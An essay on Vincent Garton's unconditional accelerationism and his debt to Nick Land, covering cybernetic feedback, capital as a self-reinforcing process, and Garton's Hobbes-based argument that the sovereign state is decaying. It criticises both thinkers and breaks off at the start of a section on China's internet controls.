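# Vincent Garton's reading of Nick Land on capital, cybernetics and sovereignty

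## Who Vincent Garton is and what he took from Nick Land

Accelerationism is a family of views that treat the speeding-up of capitalism and technology as the central fact of modern history. In 2017 Vincent Garton, a writer and software engineer, helped define one branch of it, unconditional accelerationism, which attaches no political programme to the process and denies that anyone can steer it. Most of his concepts, and much of what he set out to refute, came from the English philosopher Nick Land. Garton accepted Land's early picture of capital as a process that feeds on itself, then used it to argue against the political proposals Land made some twenty years later.

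### The essays

Garton is known for a few short pieces. He first set out his position, unconditional acceleration, in "Acceleration without Conditions" (2017), and bloggers soon disputed the label. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (28 March 2017) opens with the complaint that the new branch "lacks praxis", meaning it gives its readers nothing to do.

Urbanomic, a publisher of philosophy, brought out Garton's essay *Leviathan Rots* in 2017. The title refers to the sea monster that Thomas Hobbes used in 1651 as an image of the sovereign state, and Garton argues that no state, and no multiplication of states, can contain what is now overwhelming it. The blog Synthetic Zero, in a note to *‘Leviathan Rots’ (Excerpts)*, introduced him as a student of history and political theory at Cambridge. That training shows in his footnotes, which run from a religious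 pamphlet of 1654 to Max Weber and the Nazi-era jurist Carl Schmitt, and he argues as a historian of ideas more often than as an economist or an engineer.

Garton published "Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis" on his blog on 12 June 2017. By "antipraxis" he means rejecting the assumption that a theory of acceleration must yield a programme for directing it. A later post, "Excavating the Origins of Accelerationism", was circulating by March 2019.

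Matt Colquhoun, who blogs as Xenogothic, has reproduced long extracts from these posts. In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020), Colquhoun already referred to Garton's "old blog" and "old position". A sympathetic reader chose these extracts, and they preserve Garton's conclusions better than his reasons. *Leviathan Rots* is better evidence of what Garton thought because it includes his full argument and notes.

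Palladium's *Vincent Garton* lists two articles he wrote for the magazine in 2020. The first, of 5 February, is about the Chinese political theorist Jiang Shigong and his vision of a world order with Chinese power at its centre. In the second, of 24 June, Garton and Brandon Cheong criticise Singapore's handling of its digital sovereignty; according to the standfirst, China's version "may be the strategy that endures". This is hard to reconcile with his essay announcing the obsolescence of the state form, although a standfirst is weak evidence that he changed his mind. He also continued to engage with accelerationism. The list of posts in Xenogothic's *2021* (2021) includes his response to an accelerationist debate in February of that year. Urbanomic's contributor page, *Vincent Garton*, now describes him as a software engineer, analyst and independent researcher, interested in the meeting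 point of aesthetics, technology and political economy, and in Chinese and continental philosophy.

### Nick Land, early and late

Land worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he and the cyberfeminist philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. The collective mixed philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and the occult, drifted away from the university and dissolved in the early 2000s. Land's second career began online. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts how his long 2012 essay gave the anti-democratic bloggers of "neo-reaction" a philosophical grounding and a name, the Dark Enlightenment. According to e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, Land brought a philosophical depth that the movement's other figures could not. Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, quotes Land describing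 his early texts as belonging to "another life".

Garton's use of Land depends on that break. In *Leviathan Rots*, he draws on *The Thirst for Annihilation*, Land's 1992 book, and "Cyberpositive", which Land wrote with Plant in 1994. He criticises "The Dark Enlightenment" and the patchwork, a proposal Land took up from the neo-reactionary writer Curtis Yarvin to divide the world into thousands of small sovereign states that compete for residents. Anyone looking for a way past Hobbes, Garton writes, "could do worse than to return to Land's early work". In Garton's view, the later Land has gone back to worrying about how to restrain a sovereign, a worry that the earlier Land had given good reasons to drop.

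### Feedback and deterritorialisation

The main idea Garton kept from Land's early work comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate or change themselves through feedback. Feedback occurs when the result of a process becomes one of its causes. There are two kinds, which can be distinguished with simple arithmetic.

Negative feedback corrects deviations and holds a system near a set state. If a room is 8 degrees colder than its thermostat setting and the heating halves the gap at each step, the gap runs 8, 4, 2, 1. Positive feedback amplifies deviations and drives a system away from where it started. If a deviation of 8 grows by half at each step, it runs 8, 12, 18, 27. A bank run works this way, since each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing.

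In both cases the deviation after *n* steps is 8 × *k*ⁿ, where *k* is the number it is multiplied by at each step. After ten steps, the deviation is less than a hundredth of a degree if *k* is 0.5, and more than 460 degrees if *k* is 1.5. "Negative" and "positive" don't mean bad and good here, and the arithmetic doesn't show how long a real system can keep *k* above one.

Land bases all of accelerationism on this distinction in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He takes the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine as his models of negative feedback, then connects them to the vocabulary of the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972. In their language, a negative loop produces territorialisation, which keeps a process within a limited range. Deterritorialisation is the opposite trend, in which a process loosens or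 escapes from the structures that held it in place. Land defines it as "self-reinforcing errancy, flight, or escape" and calls it "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about".

He also ties the idea to history. Commerce and industry stimulate each other, and this circuit makes modernity accelerate. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." Land's further claim that capital is itself a kind of intelligence needs much more support than this.

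Mark Fisher, a member of the Warwick circle, made a well-known complaint about Land's use of the word. In a passage that Neon Vagabond excerpts, he objected that Deleuze and Guattari had described capitalism as both dissolving old bonds and improvising new ones to keep the dissolution within limits. They called this countermovement reterritorialisation. Fisher thought that Land had kept only the dissolution, and so had lost their most important insight into how capitalism works.

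The complaint looks fair as a reading of *Anti-Oedipus*. Land does mention "partial compensations, or inhibitions", but he treats them as things that slow capital down rather than as part of what capital is. He may still be right about the world, since the stabilising half might be getting weaker. Garton shares Land's emphasis. He ends *Leviathan Rots* by calling for a theory "open and expectant towards the processes that are ripping up the Leviathan", and he gives much less attention to the processes that might be repairing it.

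### Left, right and unconditional

By 2017 accelerationists disagreed about what followed from these ideas. Left accelerationists, whose movement Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams launched with a manifesto in 2013, want to detach technological progress from capitalism and use it to build a post-capitalist society. Right accelerationism, whose main author is Land, holds that capitalism is itself the accelerating force. Its supporters welcome that force and look for political arrangements that won't hinder it. Unconditional accelerationists keep the account of capitalism as an accelerating process but adopt neither political programme.

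Land argues that Srnicek and Williams, on the left branch, could draw their line only through "a wholly artificial distinction between capitalism and modernistic technological acceleration". He says that anything able to feed social acceleration consistently will, "by essence", be capital. This makes his conclusion true by definition, because if a socialist economy did accelerate, Land would call it capital. But the difficulty is real, and others had found it without relying on his definition. O'Sullivan (2014), in *The Missing Subject of Accelerationism*, observed that accelerationists had run into the old problem of telling their own version of progress apart from capitalist development.

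In "Acceleration without Conditions", Garton criticises both left and right accelerationists for wanting to control acceleration. He accuses the left of a "high-modernist pretence to control over the uncontrollable". He says the right, despite its dark reputation, shows a "Yudkowskian concern with control and evaluation", a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Garton, right accelerationists design forms of government with bureaucratic pedantry, hoping to mould the explosion they claim to welcome. The patchwork is an obvious example, so his criticism of the right applies to Land.

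Land's introduction dismisses left accelerationism as having lapsed into traditional socialism and says that the torch has passed to "a new generation of brilliant young thinkers" advancing the unconditional kind. Garton's antipraxis essay quotes the same introduction's remark that accelerationism in its colder variants "tends to laugh". Some unconditional accelerationists have said that their branch is simply right accelerationism as Land first meant it.

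Colquhoun, who writes as Xenogothic, instead traces the foundation of accelerationism to Williams, who blogged in the late 2000s about what capital is in itself, apart from what it is for human beings. On this account, the unconditional branch makes more sense as an extension of Williams's thought than as a return to Land's. This may well be right about the branch, but it fits Garton less well. His footnotes point to Land, and Colquhoun describes the antipraxis essay as an explicit reaction against the "managerialism" of Srnicek and Williams.

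### A sensation before a doctrine

In "Excavating the Origins of Accelerationism", Garton sets aside the movement's branches and argues that accelerationism begins with a feeling rather than with ideas. It "emerges as a sensation of the acceleration characteristic of modernity itself", and writers who had never heard of one another have expressed it: Marx, the Japanese poet Hirato and the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. He says the name is about a decade old but the core is "impossibly ancient". On this view, a Marxist can be an accelerationist without having read Deleuze and Guattari, and accelerationism is no more a reading of Nietzsche than capitalism is a reading of Adam Smith. Garton is again drawing on Land, who called his own early philosophy, "libidinal materialism", more a "jangling of the nerves" than a body of doctrine. Garton says the same is true of accelerationism.

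The definition is useful to Garton because if accelerationism begins as something people feel when the world speeds up around them, the manifestos come afterwards and none of them can set its official doctrine. It also explains why the same mood appears in authors who agree on little else.

The drawback of this definition is that it doesn't support Garton's claims about capital and the state. People can feel just as strongly that events have escaped everyone's control in a period when a few ministries and firms control a great deal. Garton tries to supply some other support for his claims in *Leviathan Rots*.

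Garton defines accelerationism as a sensation, which can also outlast a movement, so the movement's dispersal does little to show that accelerationism is over. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term, saw few accelerationists left when he looked back at the end of 2025, and he opens *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) by asking why anyone should kick the corpse. Two years earlier, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) had treated the accelerationist challenge as very much alive because no one had given a convincing reason why superior AI could not replace human beings.

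### The other use of the word

Xenogothic recalls in *Nowhere Fast* that a long Guardian article by Andy Beckett introduced "accelerationism" to a general readership on 11 May 2017. Within a few years, most people who came across the word did so in news about terrorism, where it means a far-right strategy of worsening social conflict, by violence if necessary, until the present order collapses. Vincent Lê, writing as vincentl3, notes in *The No-Human Future* that when Australia's security agency raised its terrorism threat level from "possible" to "probable" in August 2024, its director-general listed "accelerationists" beside far-right extremists and jihadists. Lê distinguishes Land from this group and from the technological optimists who have adopted the word and expect something close to paradise.

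Garton had rejected the idea behind the terrorist usage of "accelerationism" before that usage became notorious. In his antipraxis essay of June 2017, he calls the notion that things must get worse so that they can get better "uninteresting". People on the left were then treating this notion as the meaning of accelerationism, but Garton says it used to be called catastrophism and that radicals had been prone to it for centuries. The Christchurch killer, whose manifesto mentioned accelerationism, attacked in March 2019. Garton also denies that any programme for directing history can work, and a plan to hasten collapse is such a programme.

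In a post of August 2019, after a week of press coverage linking accelerationism to mass shootings, Colquhoun conceded that the call to "exacerbate schism" in society was in line with some of Land's more recent writings, but added that Land had never advocated violence.

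## Capital as a process that reinforces itself

Land has held since the early 1990s that capital is a kind of intelligence. A process can reinforce itself without being intelligent, as a bank run does, so his claim needs further argument. He writes in slogans and science fiction more often than he states premises, so readers have to piece that argument together from several texts and from his answers when someone presses him.

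### From reinvestment to intelligence

The argument starts with profit. A mill owner sells cloth for more than it cost to make and spends the difference on better looms, which make the next surplus larger. Land's circuit of commerce and industry is the same process on the scale of whole societies. He writes that it "grows in order to grow," and in his 2017 introduction he describes it as depending less and less on anything outside it.

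In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê explains why owners put most of their profits back into production instead of spending them on themselves. A firm that falls behind on machinery loses customers to one that has kept up, so competition compels both to reinvest. Successful investments then show up in prices, through lower costs, cheaper goods and higher profits. The process doesn't require anyone to want the overall result. Land told Lê that he agreed with a great deal of this, and gave the example of northern Italy. Its rival city-states could not agree on common aims, and engineers offered their inventions to one after another. A city that bought a useful device gained an edge over its neighbours, who then had a reason to buy one too.

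This process both produces technology and uses it. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for steam engines, and engineers now design computer chips on computers. Because reinvestment improves the means of reinvesting, the rate of growth can rise. If 100 grows by 10% and then, thanks to better machines, by 12%, it reaches 123.2 after two rounds, instead of the 121 it would reach at a steady 10%. "Meltdown", which Land presented at a Warwick conference in 1994, takes the idea to an extreme. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, describes its "technocapital singularity" as a point at which markets, machinery and intelligence have joined so tightly that capitalism runs as an autonomous circuit.

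In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian study of Land's concept of capital, Tuomas (2022) writes that Land concludes in "Machinic Desire" (1993) that artificial intelligence is an intruder arriving with planetary "technocapital", not a laboratory project. Land later told an interviewer that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process.

The slogan seems to rest on defining intelligence by its functions. A market gathers information through prices, tries out rival methods, keeps the profitable ones, and improves the equipment it uses to do all this. If intelligence is whatever does these things, a market has it, whether or not it is conscious. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued that prices coordinate knowledge no single person possesses. Land, who admires Hayek's instinct for spontaneous order, adds machinery and runaway growth to this account.

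Land also had a philosophical motive. According to Lê's essay *The No-Human Future*, around 1988 Land hoped an insurrection against capitalism would break people's habit of seeing themselves as the centre of reality. By 1993 he thought capitalist technology would do this better, since a coming superintelligence would show how limited human intelligence is. This helps explain why the claim appealed to him, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

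### What Garton takes over

Garton relies on much less. In *Leviathan Rots*, he refers to "the terminal development of technocapitalism as it overwhelms the state", but he uses the phrase to tell theorists what they must now do and does not argue for the claim it contains. The essay does not explain how profits are reinvested in machinery, and it gives no figures for trade or investment. Its historical evidence concerns how states arise from war, and it cites Land's early work mainly for its reading of Nietzsche on the state. The antipraxis essay lists "capital accumulation and social complexification" among the horrors that dwarf the human agent.

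Garton assumes that capital and technology outrun institutions, and he offers no argument that capital is intelligent. He may not need one, because a process can overwhelm institutions without being intelligent. But he does need the process to keep growing faster than institutions can adapt, and for that he relies on Land's account of the self-reinforcing loop.

Garton moves further away from Land in his later essay "Language Inhuman" (2023). He calls the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the "definitive automation" of liberalism's central activity, which he takes to be the production of language. He imagines getting beyond liberalism through a decision to institute artificial intelligence as a form of state, whereas for Land artificial intelligence grows out of capital whatever anyone decides.

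Garton notes in the same essay that language models trained on their own output rapidly lose coherence. The problem has not stopped models from improving since 2023, but it is an awkward example for any theory of self-reinforcement, because feeding a process its own output can degrade it instead of improving it.

### Growth with a ceiling

Positive feedback alone doesn't prove that a process will escape its limits. A total of 100 that grows by 10% a round becomes 110, then 121, and about 11,739 after fifty rounds. Suppose instead that a limit, perhaps on fuel or customers, caps the total at 200, and that growth slows as the total nears the cap. Each round then adds 0.1 × *x* × (1 − *x*/200), where *x* is the current total. From 100 the total rises to 105, then to about 110, and to about 147 after ten rounds. After fifty it is about 199, and growth has almost stopped. The feedback is positive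 in both cases, since the growth still comes from the total itself.

It is hard to tell from early growth whether a ceiling exists. With a ceiling of 20,000, the first two rounds give 109.95 and about 120.9, almost the same as with unlimited growth. The long record of industrial expansion is likewise compatible with a distant limit.

Land answers this in "Circuitries", a 1992 essay collected in *Fanged Noumena*. He quotes a writer on cybernetics who says that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system. Land replies that this describes only short-range runaway, a burst of growth in quantity that exhausts itself. Long-range runaway redesigns whatever is growing, so that what continues is no longer the thing that met the limit. In the example, once the total reaches 190, it grows by less than 1 a round. A new technology that lifted the ceiling to 400 would raise that growth to nearly 10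 a round.

This is a good reply, and industrial economies have done something like it by turning to new fuels. But it took an invention to raise the limit, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the next invention will come in time. One of Land's own examples of a long-range runaway also weakens his case. The "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which are ordered patterns such as the convection cells in a heated liquid, last only while energy flows in from outside.

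Tuomas sets Land's singularity against the threat of climate crisis. Climate change could be worse than a fixed ceiling, because growth itself may lower the ceiling. If the total stood at 190 and damage cut the ceiling from 200 to 150, the total would fall to about 185 in the next round under the same formula. Land's nearest answer is again redesign. The process might produce enough clean energy before the damage catches up with it, but the timing is uncertain.

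Land himself describes a different limit on growth. He complained to Lê that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other projects instead of feeding them back into production. If half of each 10% surplus goes elsewhere, capital of 100 grows to 105 and then 110.25, and if all of it does, growth stops. The 2017 introduction allows for this diversion. It uses the term "uncompensated capitalism" and describes the circuit as in place only to some degree, though a highly consequential one. Land's loop therefore partly describes what capital would do if people stopped diverting its output.

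### Selection, prices and destiny

Even a feedback loop that grew without limit might have no purposes. Natural selection also acts on variants and keeps those that reproduce. Over time it has produced eyes and wings, but biologists don't think it intended to. Tyler uses "teleonomy" for systems that behave as if they had goals but have no conscious intentions. He thinks Land slips from this idea into treating capital as an agent in its own right, when it only appears autonomous.

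Land accepts part of the point. He gives capital no purpose except itself, and "Circuitries" treats planning as a relic of belief in a divine designer. Lê offers a fuller defence, which he calls means-ends reversal. Whatever people want, they need means to get it, and competition keeps them improving those means until the improvement becomes the real end. He compares this with "instrumental convergence", the thesis of the AI theorists Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro that an intelligent system with almost any goal would pursue certain useful subgoals.

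Bostrom and Omohundro's systems already have a goal, and they pursue the subgoals in order to reach it. So even if everyone needs certain means, it doesn't follow that those means are the final goal of anyone, or of capital. A more modest claim about behaviour, that competing firms act much alike whatever their owners want, is important and probably true. But it makes capital intelligent only in the sense that evolution is.

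The information in this process comes from prices, which still depend on people. A factory buys looms because it expects someone to buy cloth. Land ranks *Human Action*, by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, above Hayek's work as a system. But Lê reports that Mises rejected the idea of the market as an autonomous machine and traced the market back to the decisions of individual people. Lê sides with Hayek on this. When Land calls mankind capital's "temporary host", he grants that capital depends on people for now, but the description doesn't show that this dependence will end. For it to end, machines would have to buy mainly from other machines and keep doing so after human demand had fallen away, and no such economy exists yet.

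Prices also measure less than the argument requires. A factory can cut its costs by using a better machine, paying lower wages or dumping its waste in a river, and the price of its goods doesn't show which. Competition can therefore reward things other than technical improvement. Tyler's complaint that Land's account neglects labour, law and class conflict has force here, because all three help determine which of these methods a firm can use.

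Tuomas also objects that Land gives history a fixed destination. Land's early philosophy described desire as chaotic and without a goal, but his essays of the 1990s describe history as heading toward a technological singularity in which machines surpass human beings. He expected artificial intelligence to overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, and in 2026 that forecast looks much better than it did at the time. But an accurate forecast would not show that history had to turn out that way, or that the market is itself an intelligence, since people can build intelligent machines in a market that isn't one.

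When Lê put a version of this problem to him, Land answered with Calvinist theology. He said that from the standpoint of people acting, the future is open and capitalism might fail, but from the standpoint of providence the outcome is settled, because capitalism "has already taken the future". He called providence the stronger side, but admitted that Calvinists never explained how it fits with human agency. Earlier in the same conversation, however, he had called it "in some sense deluded" to believe that capitalism must win because nothing else makes sense. The two remarks are consistent if providence is a way of looking at history rather than a prediction about it. But then it can't support a prediction, so Tuomas's objection still holds.

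### Borrowing to build AI

The borrowing that pays for AI, which Garton does not discuss, is a hard case for the theory he inherited because it closely resembles Land's loop. Technology companies borrow to buy computing power and use it to train better models. Better models raise the profits that investors expect, which makes it easier to borrow more. The models also help engineers write code for later models, so the technology is an input to its own development.

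The money can also travel in a circle, as when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The purchase looks like outside demand, although the seller supplied the cash. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

The loop could break between the models and the profits if lenders decided that revenue was arriving too slowly, even while the models improved every month. Borrowing would then cost more, companies would buy less computing power, and the cutback would lower expectations again. If borrowing shrank by 10% each round, it would fall from 100 to 90, then to 81. This could happen without a shortage of chips or electricity, and it would still be positive feedback, but amplifying a fall.

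Land could reply that a crash is part of the process. In his 2017 introduction, he makes no distinction between destroying capitalism and intensifying it, and says that "creative destruction" is the whole of it. New owners could buy bankrupt companies' data centres cheaply, and the models would still work. The railway manias of the nineteenth century ruined many investors but left the track behind.

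This is a plausible account of what happens to the technology. But it lets Land count both a boom and a bust as acceleration. To make his claim testable, he would have to name an outcome that would count against it, such as a slump after which spending on computing stayed low for decades and models stopped improving.

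## Why Garton thinks the sovereign state cannot contain the process

Garton thinks no government can contain the process Land describes, although one could in principle interrupt the circuit by taxing away the surplus or seizing the factories. His reason is political rather than economic. In *Leviathan Rots*, he draws on Hobbes and the English Civil War to argue that the sovereign, the authority that has the final say in a state and answers to no higher human power, cannot stay above conflict once someone seriously challenges its right to rule.

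### The prophet and the state

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, compares the state to an artificial man whose soul is sovereignty, whose sickness is sedition and whose death is civil war. The frontispiece shows this man as a giant king made up of his subjects. The title suggests a more frightening creature, since the Leviathan of the Book of Job is armoured and breathes fire. The jurist Carl Schmitt complained in 1938, in noticeably anti-Semitic terms, that Hobbes had picked the wrong symbol for a rational state. Garton thinks the symbol fits. In Job nothing on earth can match Leviathan, but God stands above it, so anyone who can claim to speak for God outranks the state.

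People in Hobbes's time called such a person an Enthusiast. A tax rebel may give up if the king lowers the tax or threatens him with prison, but neither works well on someone who believes God has ordered the revolt. In *Behemoth*, his later history of the Civil War, Hobbes traced the fighting to sects that multiplied once people could read Scripture in English and interpret it for themselves. Nearly half of *Leviathan* deals with theology, prophecy and demons. Garton thinks the whole book depends on this half, which modern readers find embarrassing.

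Garton supports this with the history of the word "catastrophe". Perhaps its earliest surviving use in the general modern sense is in a 1654 pamphlet by a Fifth Monarchist, a member of a sect that expected Christ's kingdom to replace earthly ones. The pamphleteer used it for God's resolve to change the form of government. Garton thinks the state exists to hold off catastrophe, and that the Enthusiast threatens the state by welcoming catastrophe as God's will.

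### From outward obedience to total control

If the danger comes from what people believe, the state has to control belief. Garton quotes Hobbes's remark that the founders of pagan states took care to make people think their religious rules came from a source higher than the founders. As prophets become more threatening, the state must denounce them more fiercely and insist that its own doctrine is the truth, as the prophets do. Garton calls the state a "demonic machine", one enthusiasm mobilised against all the others. In an emergency, its control extends beyond religion to "all thought, all ideology, all behaviour".

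Hobbes did not ask the sovereign to police all behaviour. In chapter 37 of *Leviathan*, on miracles, he writes that a private man "has always the liberty, because thought is free", to believe or disbelieve in his heart. He must follow the sovereign only when he professes his faith in public. In chapter 47, Hobbes says there ought to be "no power over the consciences of men" except the word of God. By then the English bishops and Presbyterians had lost their authority, and each Christian could follow whichever preacher he liked. Hobbes thought this was "perhaps the best" arrangement, so long as it caused no strife. He was no liberal, and in the same chapter he blames Christian rulers for letting their universities teach sedition, but policing universities is much narrower than policing all behaviour.

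Garton mentions Schmitt's claim that Spinoza found a "barely visible crack" in Hobbes's theory and let liberalism in through it. He doesn't explain that the crack was this same freedom of inward belief, which Schmitt thought had killed the Leviathan from inside. Together, the two readings give Garton a better argument than the one he makes. A state leaves room for the next prophet unless it polices belief, which would turn it into a sect.

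The dilemma holds only if outward obedience is never enough for the state, but it often has been. Many states have tolerated rival churches for centuries. Garton could answer that he is describing extreme conditions, in which large numbers of people would sooner die than conform. But emergencies end, and Britain, which censored its press, rationed food and directed people to jobs during the Second World War, dropped all of these controls within ten years of victory. Garton gives no reason why a state that may have to behave like a sect in an emergency can't stop afterwards.

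### How a sect becomes a state

Garton uses Max Weber's account of the "routinisation of charisma" to argue that the change also runs the other way. People first gather around a leader because of the leader's personal gifts. To last, the group needs offices, rules and an income, and its officials end up rationing what the leader once gave directly. Garton's examples are the early Christians, who became the Catholic Church, and the Raëlians, a UFO religion that developed a bureaucracy.

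Hobbes had told much the same story in 1651. In his account, the apostles' converts obeyed them out of reverence. Assemblies of presbyters then made their own decisions binding, the bishops of the chief cities took authority over other clergy, and finally the bishop of Rome took authority over the bishops. Hobbes called these last three steps knots on Christian liberty. He described the English untying them in reverse order, starting with Elizabeth I's break with the pope, and thought the resulting liberty might be worth keeping. Garton leaves out the untying and writes of history "oscillating endlessly between sect and church".

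The Hobbes scholar J. Matthew Hoye has since given Garton some support on the founding of states. In the European Hobbes Society's *On J. Matthew Hoye*, he argues that Hobbes did have a theory of how new regimes begin, and that it relies on wisdom, sincerity, love and divine revelation. The founder in this theory looks much like a prophet. Garton had seen the same figure in Rousseau's Legislator, the genius who gives a people its constitution.

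Radicals who dislike Hobbes often turn to Rousseau, and Garton argues against this alternative using a letter Rousseau wrote to Mirabeau in July 1767. Rousseau says the great problem of politics is to find a government that places the law above man. He admits he thinks no such government can be found, and in that case he would wish "the despot could be God". Garton sees this pattern in the Montagnards, the radical faction of the French Revolution, and in the Leninists. Both thought the old order had corrupted the people, who therefore needed political education, but the education never finished and the dictatorship that was supposed to provide it remained in power.

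Garton calls the person who makes this mistake the Relative Enthusiast. She attacks the state in the name of a higher authority, such as God or the true will of the people. Once she wins, she must silence the next person who claims to speak for that authority against her, so she installs a state "by sociological inevitability". Garton makes a good case that victorious rebels build states, but a much weaker one that they always build despotisms. Garton's evidence is two revolutions and a letter, which can't establish an inevitability. The American revolutionaries also appealed to their Creator and founded a state, but in 1801 its rulers lost an election and handed power to their opponents.

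### Land's restrained sovereign

Garton then turns to *The Dark Enlightenment*, a later work in which Land asks how the sovereign can be stopped, or at least dissuaded, "from devouring society". Garton replies that Schmitt had already asked this and failed to answer it. Shortly before the Nazis took power, Schmitt tried to distinguish a state that is total in quality, or strong enough to preserve itself, from one that is total in quantity and meddles in everything. Garton thinks the distinction collapses in an emergency, because a state whose survival is threatened will meddle in whatever it needs to. Hobbes reaches a similar conclusion more directly, writing that a king whose power someone else can limit is not sovereign, because the sovereign is whoever can limit him.

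Land had conceded much of this. He credits Yarvin with recognising that sovereignty cannot be "eliminated, caged, or controlled", and says that a constitution has only as much authority as the power that interprets it allows. Yarvin would run the state as a company. Shareholders would own it, their board would hire the managers, and residents would be customers who could leave but not vote, an arrangement Land summarises as "No voice, free exit."

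In this scheme, the fear of losing customers restrains the sovereign, and nothing Garton cites from Schmitt resembles this restraint. Garton's comparison therefore misses Land's main safeguard, but he could have extended his argument to cover it. Exit stays free only while the sovereign permits it, and a state that is losing its taxpayers in a crisis has a strong motive to close the border, as East Germany did in 1961. Survival would then matter more than profit, even if shareholders might object that trapping residents is bad for business in the long term.

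Yarvin himself seems to have lost interest in the safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* accuses him of using his old scheme since 2015 to reassure people about autocracy in general, while the autocrat he excuses adopts none of it. If that is right, Yarvin no longer insists on restraining the sovereign, even in theory.

### The patchwork and its empires

In *Patchwork*, Yarvin (2008) envisioned tens or even hundreds of thousands of mini-countries. Garton refuses to call the scheme fascist, because fascists want one state to conquer without limit. He compares it to *cuius regio*, the principle that let each German prince choose the religion of his own territory. He objects that competition between states favours states. Competition among China's warring kingdoms ended in the Qin Empire, and competition among the Greek cities ended in Alexander's empire. The Italian city-states of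 the Renaissance produced *raison d'état*, the doctrine that a state may break ordinary moral rules to preserve itself.

Land has used the same Italian cities to show how rivalry drives invention. He and Garton can both be right, because a city that buys a better cannon advances technology and also makes itself harder to defy.

Garton's examples vary in strength. Qin fits well, because it was one of the competing kingdoms and conquered the rest. Alexander fits less well, because Macedon was a monarchy that conquered the Greek cities from outside. Europe is a counterexample. Its states fought one another for centuries, and neither Napoleon nor Hitler united them in a lasting empire. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. But many of the small ones survive because larger powers protect them, and a world made up only of mini-countries would have no larger powers to do this.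 Europe does support Garton's more modest claim, since war pushed its governments to build tax offices and standing armies.

Readers sympathetic to the patchwork didn't treat Garton as an enemy. Cave Complex printed his essay in *Patchwork, A Reader* alongside Yarvin, Land and Peter Thiel. Colquhoun tried to rescue the idea from what Xenogothic's *Patchwork 101* (2018) calls the "oppressive legacy" of Moldbug (Yarvin's pen name). In Xenogothic's *The Ethics of Exit* (2018), he recast it as a way out for minority communities, under the motto "Solidarity without similarity". This patchwork is kinder than Yarvin's, but Garton's objection applies to it too, because a small community that has left a state will need an army or a protector if its neighbours are stronger.

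### War as the source of the state

Garton bases his own position on Nietzsche, as Land read him in *The Thirst for Annihilation*. Hobbes held that people create the state to end the war of all against all, whereas in Nietzsche's account war creates the state, when a military caste conquers a population and settles over it. The war then continues inside the state. Garton's example is Sparta, which declared war on its own subjects every year. On this view, the state is a by-product of war, and war can do away with it as easily as produce it.

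The contrast with Hobbes is less sharp than Garton makes it. Chapter 20 of *Leviathan* deals with states founded by conquest. Hobbes thinks they differ from states founded by agreement only in that people submit because they fear the conqueror rather than each other. He denies that a violent beginning makes the later peace unreal. Garton's argument needs that peace to be unreal, but the origin of a state can't settle the question, since an institution can outgrow its origins.

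Garton's modern evidence creates a larger difficulty. He cites Peter Turchin's theory that great empires arose from an arms race between nomads and settled peoples, in which each side grew in response to the other. This self-reinforcing loop produces bigger states, and Garton's case against the patchwork also depends on competition making states stronger. If both points are true, war and rivalry should renew the state as often as they wreck it. After Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, for example, the Prussians rebuilt their army and administration and helped to defeat him. Garton's prediction that the state form itself will decay therefore requires today's conflicts to work differently from the ones that built states, but he doesn't try to show that they do.

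Garton uses Nietzsche's picture to describe someone who could escape the Relative Enthusiast's fate. The Absolute Enthusiast is indifferent to the state, "even ironical", and wants neither to capture it nor to replace it, so she never gains the power that would turn her into a despot. Garton calls the corresponding outlook the Anti-Leviathan. It is a way of theorising, without a party or plan, about the dissolution going on inside existing states, which he calls the "infectious patchwork within the state", rather than about new states. But the Absolute Enthusiast's indifference doesn't weaken the state, so dissolving it is left entirely to capital and technology.

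### Courts and contracts

Capital depends heavily on the state, which is good reason to doubt that technocapitalism is overwhelming it. A bank that lends money for a data centre counts on a court to hand over the building if the borrower defaults. Companies can hire private arbitrators, but when the loser refuses to pay, the winner still needs someone with the power to seize property.

Patri Friedman, one of the people keenest to leave the state behind, has run into this problem. Land quotes him calling free exit "the only Universal Human Right", and he later set up a fund to build new cities in developing countries. According to a Bloomberg report that Colquhoun reproduces in Xenogothic's *Patri Friedman and the English Paternal Function*, the fund invests in local organisations that obtain government approvals and hire retired British judges to enforce a legal code based on common law.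 Friedman told Bloomberg that the justice system mattered more than the tax breaks. His business plan is weak evidence about capitalism as a whole, but he had good reason to do without judges if he could.

Garton could reply that capital's dependence on the state does not protect the state, since parasites sometimes kill their hosts. Capital might wear down the tax base and public loyalty that courts rely on. That is possible, but a parasite that kills its host usually dies too. If lenders could no longer enforce their loans, they would stop lending, and the process that was supposed to outlast the state would slow down.

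### China, Singapore and Garton's second thoughts

In 2020 Garton co-wrote an article about how well China had censored the internet, which once looked like the technology most likely to dissolve borders. Hiebert (2026), in *The Splinternet Has Arrived*, recalls Bill Clinton joking in 2000 that China's attempt was like nailing Jell-O to a wall.

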